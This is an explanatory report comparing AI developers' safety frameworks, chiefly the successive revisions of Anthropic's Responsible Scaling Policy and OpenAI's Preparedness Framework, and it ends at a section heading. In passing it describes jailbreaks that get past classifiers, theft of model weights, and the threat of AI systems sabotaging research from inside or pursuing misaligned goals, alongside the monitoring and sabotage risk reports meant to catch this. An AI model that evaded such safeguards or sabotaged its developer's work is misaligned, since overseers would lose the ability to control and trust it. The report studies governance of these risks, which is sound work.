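# Revisable AI safety frameworks: flexibility versus credible precommitment

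## What are AI developers' safety frameworks, and what do they promise?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and which safeguards it will adopt if it finds any. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first one, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), in September 2023. It covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

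Ten more companies have joined them since. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations and proposed the idea in 2023, keeps an updated comparison of the frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. More than half of them announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies in March 2026, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

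These frameworks began as voluntary texts; no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to write one in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more signed up later. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published texts, lists six signatories that had published none by late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks when writing legal duties for developers.

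By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight for halting its development. All twelve include provisions for revision, which developers have used freely. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its original framework, a commitment to pause, and by May 2026 it had reached its eighth version. Whether such revision is a strength or a defect depends a good deal on what the frameworks promise.

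### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary until they are. The dangerous capability in the "if" half is called the capability threshold. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can sign the same commitment, because it requires strong safeguards only once the capability exists. Someone who expects that never to happen can regard the commitment as a modest expense for testing.

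Biological weapons are the clearest example, because nearly every framework covers them and one developer has gone through most of the steps. In the version of the RSP that applied in spring 2025, Anthropic's threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and deploy it.

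The developer then has to find out whether a model can do that. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment in which determined novices are given some money, basic equipment and the model, told to produce and release a weapon, and compared with a control group that has everything except the model. Nobody can run this experiment. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but that is slow and expensive, so most testing relies on something easier, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Because these tests are deliberately less demanding than the real task, a model that does badly on them is very unlikely to be much help in making a weapon. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, since answering questions is a long way from coaching someone through laboratory work. The easier tests can therefore rule out a dangerous capability but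 can't confirm one, and as models improve, a developer should expect to spend more and more time unable to tell which side of the threshold its model is on.

Developers also have to test early enough to leave time to respond. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power needed to train a model if training methods had not improved. It aimed to set its warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. A model just under the threshold at one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, when it would still be at least a third below the level of concern. A year later, in the update notes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not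 confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic's policy required the safeguards whenever the company could not establish that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several other developers either announced early-warning alerts or said they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold.

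The "then" half had two parts. To stop users from getting weapons advice out of Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous material. It backed them with monitoring and rewards for outsiders who found a "jailbreak", a way of talking the model past its restrictions. To stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let them run it without these protections, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights make a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be easier to catch. Anthropic designed all this against sophisticated criminals and similar groups, and did not claim that it would stop a state.

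Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the extra safeguards running. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the ordinary protections, according to the models' system card (the safety documentation that accompanies a release). The company also reserved the option to remove the extra safeguards if later testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

The commitment called for delay if the safeguards were not ready, but no delay was needed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started building the safeguards before any model required them, because it expected that one soon would. If-then commitments are supposed to prompt this kind of preparation, so the case supports the use of frameworks as planning tools. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a finished model for months while competitors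 released theirs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2023

Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the models that existed at the time, which might offer some weapons-related information but too unreliably to be useful. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without human help. Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4.

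Anthropic did not define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) in 2023 because it thought any definition it wrote then would not last. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, but nobody had built the systems that the higher ASLs were meant to cover. Anthropic instead promised to define each level before training models at the level below, an approach it called "iterative commitments".

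The sentence that drew the most attention came early in the document, in bold type. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding level. Scaling here means increasing a model's capabilities, through more computing power or better algorithms. Several other provisions gave the pause some substance. Anthropic said that it would manage its finances so that it could afford one. It spelled out what would happen when a test raised the alarm and the safeguards were not ready:

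- Training stops while staff analyse how dangerous the model is.
- If they conclude that the test was too cautious, they write a better test and update the policy before training resumes.
- If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and implemented the security measures for it.
- If the model has already passed the level, the company locks down access to the weights at once, and senior executives consider whether to delete them.

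From the first version, revising the document was one of the legitimate ways for Anthropic to end a pause. This was sensible, since a bad test should not halt a company indefinitely, but it made the original pause commitment only as firm as the judgment of the people who decide when a test is bad. Anthropic's board had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, and the changes had to appear in the published text before they took effect. There was also an exception for extreme emergencies.

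OpenAI opened its Preparedness Framework by describing it as "a living document", a phrase Anthropic has since adopted for the RSP, and called its own risk thresholds speculative. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and the model's autonomy. OpenAI would score each model with and without safeguards. Based on the score with safeguards, it would deploy only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below.

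Under these rules, a model would rate as high if it gave anyone with an introductory biology course meaningful help in creating a CBRN threat. OpenAI could keep developing the model but could not deploy it until safeguards brought the score down to medium. Restricting access to trusted users might count as a safeguard. So the beta framework contained real stopping rules, though OpenAI described pausing as a last resort and gave it less prominence than Anthropic did.

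The company's management held most of the power to change those rules. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members management appointed, would assess each case and make a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate would then decide, with or without the group's participation, and the board could reverse the decision. Proposals to amend the framework went through the same process, so the same people judged whether a model satisfied the rules and whether the rules should change.

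### Procedure, statement of intent, promise

People who argue about revisions often have different objects in mind, because a single framework can do several jobs at once.

A safety framework can be an internal procedure. Anthropic's 2023 policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer who reports to the board each quarter, and OpenAI's called for monthly reports on risk. Rules like these set what staff test and when, and help managers decide whom to hire. Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to recruit heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. A company owes outsiders little explanation when it changes an internal procedure.

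A framework can also tell the public what the developer currently intends. Google DeepMind's 2024 text is a good example. The company wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", and it left the choice of safeguards to be made case by case. xAI's policy, in the passage that METR reproduces, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". If such plans change, readers can fairly ask to be told, but the developer has not wronged them merely by changing its mind.

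A promise matters more when others rely on it. An engineer might take a job because of it, or a legislator might decide that a bill can wait. Revising the promise then harms people who had no part in the revision. Anthropic used the language of promises more than most developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until the company had safeguards that kept the risks at an acceptable level. Williams and Freund report that many people took the pause commitment as binding, although later versions of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

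The documents seldom separate these jobs. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government, calls the RSP a set of "technical and organizational protocols", which sounds like procedure, but the next sentence calls the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. Vague wording makes the jobs even harder to tell apart. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks against criteria for good risk management and found it hard to tell from the texts whether companies had kept their commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51 percent on these criteria, almost triple the median.

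### Two views of revision

One view is that responsible developers should revise their frameworks often. Nobody had written a framework before 2023, and the science of testing models for dangerous abilities was barely older. Carnegie Endowment's primer describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that many of the tests and safeguards in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Anthropic has said that the governance of such risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and concluded from its first year under the RSP that it needed more flexibility. On this view, a framework that its developer could not easily change would lock in mistakes made when developers knew least, and a new version usually reflects something the developer has learned.

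Others worry about what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep. A commitment to pause is easy to keep while safeguards keep up with capabilities. It becomes hard when a model is ready, the safeguards are not, and a competitor is about to release, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from rewriting its policy. If the developer can do so with little consequence, outsiders have little reason to expect restraint, however sincere the original promise was. The Carnegie Endowment primer also acknowledges that, in the long run, voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Those who share this worry want a developer to lose something when it weakens a commitment, and they want that loss settled before the developer is tempted.

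## How has Anthropic changed its policy since 2023?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Versions 2.0 (October 2024) and 3.0 (February 2026) were rewrites, and the other six revisions each changed a few provisions. Most of the reasons given below for these changes come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This is the company's own account, so it may be incomplete even where it seems sensible.

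A developer can loosen an if-then commitment by weakening the safeguards it requires once a model crosses a capability threshold, or by moving the threshold so that fewer models cross it. Moving the threshold is easier to overlook because the list of safeguards stays the same. Anthropic has done both, but it has also added thresholds and reporting duties that the 2023 policy lacked.

### October 2024: a more flexible policy

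In the 2023 policy, "ASL-3" referred to both a kind of model and the safeguards it required. A model with any one of several dangerous abilities counted as an ASL-3 model and needed all the ASL-3 safeguards. In version 2.0, an ASL was only a group of safeguards, and Anthropic listed the dangerous abilities separately as capability thresholds, each with its own required safeguards.

Anthropic explained that this separation let it match safeguards to particular abilities. Filtering customers' requests makes sense if a model can help a customer make a weapon, but it does little about a model that speeds up research inside the company. The separation also let Anthropic revise a threshold without changing the safeguards, which it has done several times since.

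Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as grounds for ASL-3. Version 2.0 turned this into a "checkpoint", which would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would not automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic said it had originally chosen these abilities to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought they justified ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development, because Anthropic worried that progress might then outrun its ability to evaluate the risks.

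Version 2.0 also changed the approach to testing. Staff no longer had to run tests specified in advance, but they had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new rule is stricter in one respect, since the company must argue that a model is safe even if no test has shown otherwise. But it is much harder for an outsider to check an argument written after the results are in than to check a score against a number written down a year earlier.

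Anthropic dropped several of those numbers, including the sixfold safety margin and a requirement to use 1 percent of compute on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance during a test. It replaced them with general requirements to match the effort an adversary would make and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It said specific methods went out of date too quickly.

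Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed more time between full evaluations. Anthropic had promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute and after three months of improvements made once its main training was over. The new version kept the first rule but extended the three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The company had also recently missed the three-month deadline by three days. A longer interval leaves more time for a dangerous ability to appear unnoticed, so the change is an improvement only if the tests became more thorough.

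Anthropic similarly rewrote the ASL-3 safeguards as standards to meet instead of lists of controls to install. It allowed lighter protections for internal use and trusted users. It also withdrew its ASL-2 promise to protect models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's outputs, because it thought models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need this protection.

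In return, the company committed to writing Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports to support its decisions, seeking criticism from staff and outside experts, and keeping a public page of summaries. Version 2.0 also widened the exception for cases where competitors act recklessly. The central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards remained, but what counted as adequate now depended more on the company's judgment.

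### 2025: new thresholds and a narrower security standard

Version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two. Williams and Freund describe AI R&D-4 as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 as the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in effective compute.

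In the same version, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. It replaced this with a general commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards because, it said, thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The change was a reasonable consequence of separating thresholds from safeguards. Anthropic also made it less than two months before releasing its first model under ASL-3, by which time the old promise would have required a definition of ASL-4. The new thresholds provided part of that definition, although, as Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards themselves.

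On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 of the policy amended a footnote on the ASL-3 security standard, which specifies which thieves Anthropic must be able to stop from taking a model's weights. Until then, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees acting for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

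Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that ASL-3 served:

- For weapons, the main danger was that large numbers of people would use a model with no safeguards. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past the safeguards generally, than through theft. The few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.
- For AI research, the danger was that AI systems would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

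Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet this standard, eight days later. The argument would have been just as good months earlier, so the company may have narrowed the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. But people also tend to read a requirement closely when they are about to certify that they meet it, and Anthropic may have noticed only then that the wording covered more than it intended. Either explanation would account for a change in the last days before a release. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic's security team could have met the earlier wording.

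### February 2026: a threshold that was hard to rule out

Once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to develop an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) and explained how the company had mitigated those risks.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had given the same warning when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5. It had also promised then to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying only on an uncertain judgment about the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report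 with the February announcement.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect and merged AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 into a single threshold, which a model crosses if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously used this test for AI R&D-5, the higher of the two. The merger therefore removed the lower threshold, although a model might replace a junior researcher long before it could double the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 also dropped the duty to write an affirmative case, and Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at the higher threshold.

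The sequence looks bad, but some facts count against the simplest suspicion, that Anthropic saw the threshold approaching and hurriedly deleted it. Rewriting the whole policy must have taken longer than two weeks. The sabotage reports also already served much of the affirmative case's purpose, and version 3.0 continued this by adding a category for high-stakes sabotage, under which Anthropic will describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk.

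Still, the drafters knew that the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming hard to rule out, because Anthropic had said so when it launched Opus 4.5. In May 2025, when it was similarly uncertain about weapons, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. For AI research, it introduced sabotage reports as a precaution and then replaced the threshold. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic gave no separate reason for merging the two research thresholds, though it did complain that fixed thresholds in general had proved ambiguous. The difficulty of ruling out AI R&D-4 could therefore be an honest reason for replacing it or a convenient one, and the timing is consistent with either.

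### Version 3.0: what Anthropic gave up, and why

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it reviewed the policy's original aims and listed several successes. It said that the need to comply with ASL-3 had pushed staff to develop better classifiers, that the safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost, and that other developers and some governments had adopted similar ideas.

Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but in practice it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed one. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests by themselves could not confirm a danger. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Meanwhile, governments had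 acted slowly, and American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

The third difficulty was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone. It quoted the judgment of RAND, an American research institute, that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. SL5 is meant to protect against attacks by the most capable cyber powers. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but said that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

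In the policy itself, Anthropic gave most weight to competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the pause commitment before any pause had become necessary. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have burdensome consequences.

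What replaced the pause commitment was a table with two columns of safeguards. One column has the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do. The other has "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk low if every leading developer followed them, and which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. The gap between the columns varies:

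- For chemical and biological weapons of known kinds, Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the recommended standard continuously.
- For novel weapons with the potential for far greater harm, it plans to apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses. It recommends roughly RAND's SL4, which is meant to prevent state-level attackers from stealing the weights.
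- For automated AI research, it plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive records of its own AI development. Its recommendation is again roughly SL4, together with controls strict enough to restrain employees at every level, including the chief executive.

Williams and Freund explain that SL4 was the ASL-4 security standard under the old policy, so Anthropic had committed to reaching it. They also point out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It weakened only its promises about later models. The old policy started from a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match it, while the new one starts from a lower standard that Anthropic will exceed mainly if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

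Version 3.0 no longer has thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons, and it no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text and guessed that Anthropic had come to consider these risks unlikely to reach catastrophic scale.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. The first is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. System cards mostly describe what a single model can do, while a Risk Report must give an overall assessment of the risk from all the company's public models and any internal models that could add significant risk. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going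 ahead. It must acknowledge significant risks even where it thinks competitors' models would create most of them anyway.

The coverage of internal models is a real addition, since models can be dangerous before their release. But a Risk Report does not stop anything by itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report only when the case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk. Outside review is required only if a report both covers a model above the AI research threshold and has significant redactions, and Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold.

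The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic described these goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to grade its own progress openly. It hopes staff will work harder toward public goals, as they did toward ASL-3. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach them.

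The early results were good. By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had reached two goals, including the launch of its "moonshot" research projects on security. A harder goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company was only moderately confident of meeting this goal and set a deadline of January 1, 2027. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

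That is some evidence that a goal can motivate work even if it isn't a hard commitment. But Anthropic set this goal, designed the comparison and graded the result. And the pause commitment had a different purpose, which was to hold back a model the company wanted to release.

### April to July 2026: four more versions

Anthropic had to clarify its new AI research threshold within six weeks of introducing it. Readers had noticed that doubling "AI progress" could mean doubling the growth in what AI systems can do or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, adopted the first meaning and gave an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Doubling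 the rate of progress means achieving the 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

Version 3.1 changed the threshold, although Anthropic said it did not significantly change the substance of the policy. Version 3.0 had compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 instead compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research, a rate nobody can observe. Models could now also reach the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

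Version 3.2, on April 29, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role in external review.

On May 26, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old definition covered models that could "significantly help" people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, if the resulting weapons could do damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace scarce human expertise. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes would have to be able to use the model for the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, in place of the specialist they would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts. The weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

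The revision broadened the threshold to include less destructive weapons, but narrowed it to exclude models that give a team of experts significant help without replacing the specialist. The only reason given in Anthropic's changelog is that the new definition would "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, the company released Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model. If Anthropic feared that Mythos 5 would cross the old threshold, the revision came at a useful time. Under version 3.0, however, crossing it would have required the company to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and share recommendations with policymakers, but not to hold the model back. Anthropic therefore had less to gain from moving this threshold in May 2026 than it would have had a year earlier.

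Version 3.4, effective July 8, changed the AI research threshold again. Progress now had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it had seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. If AI research would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace, and AI tools restored the old pace, progress would be twice as fast as expected without AI. That could have met the threshold in version 3.1 but does not meet the one in version 3.4. Anthropic gave a coherent reason for raising the threshold. It wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development, and it said that a steady overall pace gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

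The other changes in version 3.4 loosened some requirements and added another. Anthropic would now share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because of its growth and the sensitivity of some material. A report could describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so authors would not have to add last-minute developments. But the company now had to disclose each redaction in the public version.

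### The revisions side by side

The table classifies each main change by its effect on Anthropic's duties. "Replaced" means that Anthropic substituted a new duty for an old one, and the new duty was neither clearly stricter nor clearly weaker.

| Version | Change | Effect | Model release close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | First policy, with the pause commitment | New | Claude 2, two months before |
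| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Thresholds separate from safeguards | Replaced | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week after |
| 2.0 | Affirmative case instead of fixed tests | Replaced | |
| 2.0 | Self-copying becomes a checkpoint | Loosened | |
| 2.0 | Three-month interval becomes six months | Loosened | |
| 2.0 | AI research threshold | Tightened | |
| 2.0 | Capability and Safeguards Reports | Tightened | |
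| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | State weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | Tightened and clarified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks before |
| 2.1 | No duty to define the next safety level in advance | Loosened | |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | More insiders outside the ASL-3 security standard | Loosened | Claude Opus 4, eight days after |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | No pause commitment | Loosened | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
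| 3.0 | SL4 security becomes a recommendation | Loosened | |
| 3.0 | AI research thresholds merged at the higher level | Loosened | |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports and Roadmap | Tightened | |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | New baseline for the AI research threshold | Replaced | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| 3.1 | Freedom to pause made explicit | Clarified | |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Larger role for the Trust in external review | Tightened | Claude Opus 4.7, the same month |
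| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | New definition of the novel weapons threshold | Replaced | Claude Mythos 5, two weeks after |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Second baseline for the AI research threshold | Loosened | Claude Opus 5, later that month |
| 3.4 | Fewer employees see unredacted reports | Loosened | |
| 3.4 | Disclosure of every redaction | Tightened | |

Timing alone is especially weak evidence of motive here. By 2026 Anthropic was releasing models so often that a revision on almost any date would have fallen within a few weeks of a release. Staff also have to apply the thresholds when they prepare a release, and that is when they notice what is wrong with them.

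In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic added thresholds as well as removing requirements. In 2026 it clearly tightened only the provisions on reporting, goals and review, and it weakened those that could have delayed a model or forced it to buy much stronger security. This pattern is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it could not carry those burdens alone, but also with the company finding them inconvenient.

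### November 2026: Anthropic reaches the AI research threshold

Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing newer than the August Risk Report on Anthropic's policy page. On November 10, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had announced in a stock market filing that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. On November 9, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

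METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. The August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner relays METR's calculation that the figures in the private version of the report, which METR had seen, imply a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, the choice of baseline matters a great deal, and Anthropic had changed the baseline one week before July 15.

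Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a research threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Under version 3.4, the company's own plan calls for security research, records of its AI development, alignment assessments, better internal testing and externally reviewed Risk Reports. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Version 3.4 does not include such a wait among its measures for this threshold.

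## How have OpenAI and other developers changed theirs?

OpenAI has revised its framework much less often than Anthropic. It replaced the December 2023 beta with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, and in August 2026 it announced that it would change the framework again. The one rewrite so far changed almost every rule. OpenAI had to apply the new rules in earnest in the summer of 2026, when it decided that a model called Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level.

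### From the beta to version 2

The table sets the rules that OpenAI (2023) published in the beta beside those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Deployment | Only models that score medium or below with safeguards on | High models, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
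| Further development | Only models that score high or below with safeguards on | Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development; work halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a chosen checkpoint, if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
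| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions trained for particular kinds of misuse | Fine-tuning only where it matches the access users will have |
| Misaligned models | One sentence, on critical models | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber abilities |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | Deprioritised |

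Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This comparison overstates the change because the beta framework's limit applied to risk scores with safeguards in place. In version 2, the label describes only the model's abilities, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately.

OpenAI did change how it judges safeguards. Under the beta, staff would repeat the dangerous-capability tests on the safeguarded model and see whether it did worse. A model that refuses questions about pathogens would do very badly on such a test, even if anyone with a good jailbreak could get all the answers. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed". Staff instead write a Safeguards Report that covers the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. The chief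 executive or a delegate still makes the final decision.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique of version 2, Zach Stein-Perlman agrees that the old test was inadequate but complains that OpenAI never explains how sure it must be that a safeguard works. A requirement to minimise risk "sufficiently" would allow any level of danger, because it doesn't define how much is enough. Version 2 has a better test than the beta, but it lacks the beta's fixed limit, so an outsider can no longer tell what result would stop a release.

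OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is a strange description of medium, which had been the ceiling for deployment, but it may only mean that the ceiling had never mattered in practice. OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that none of its models so far had been capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards.

### What OpenAI stopped tracking, and what it redefined

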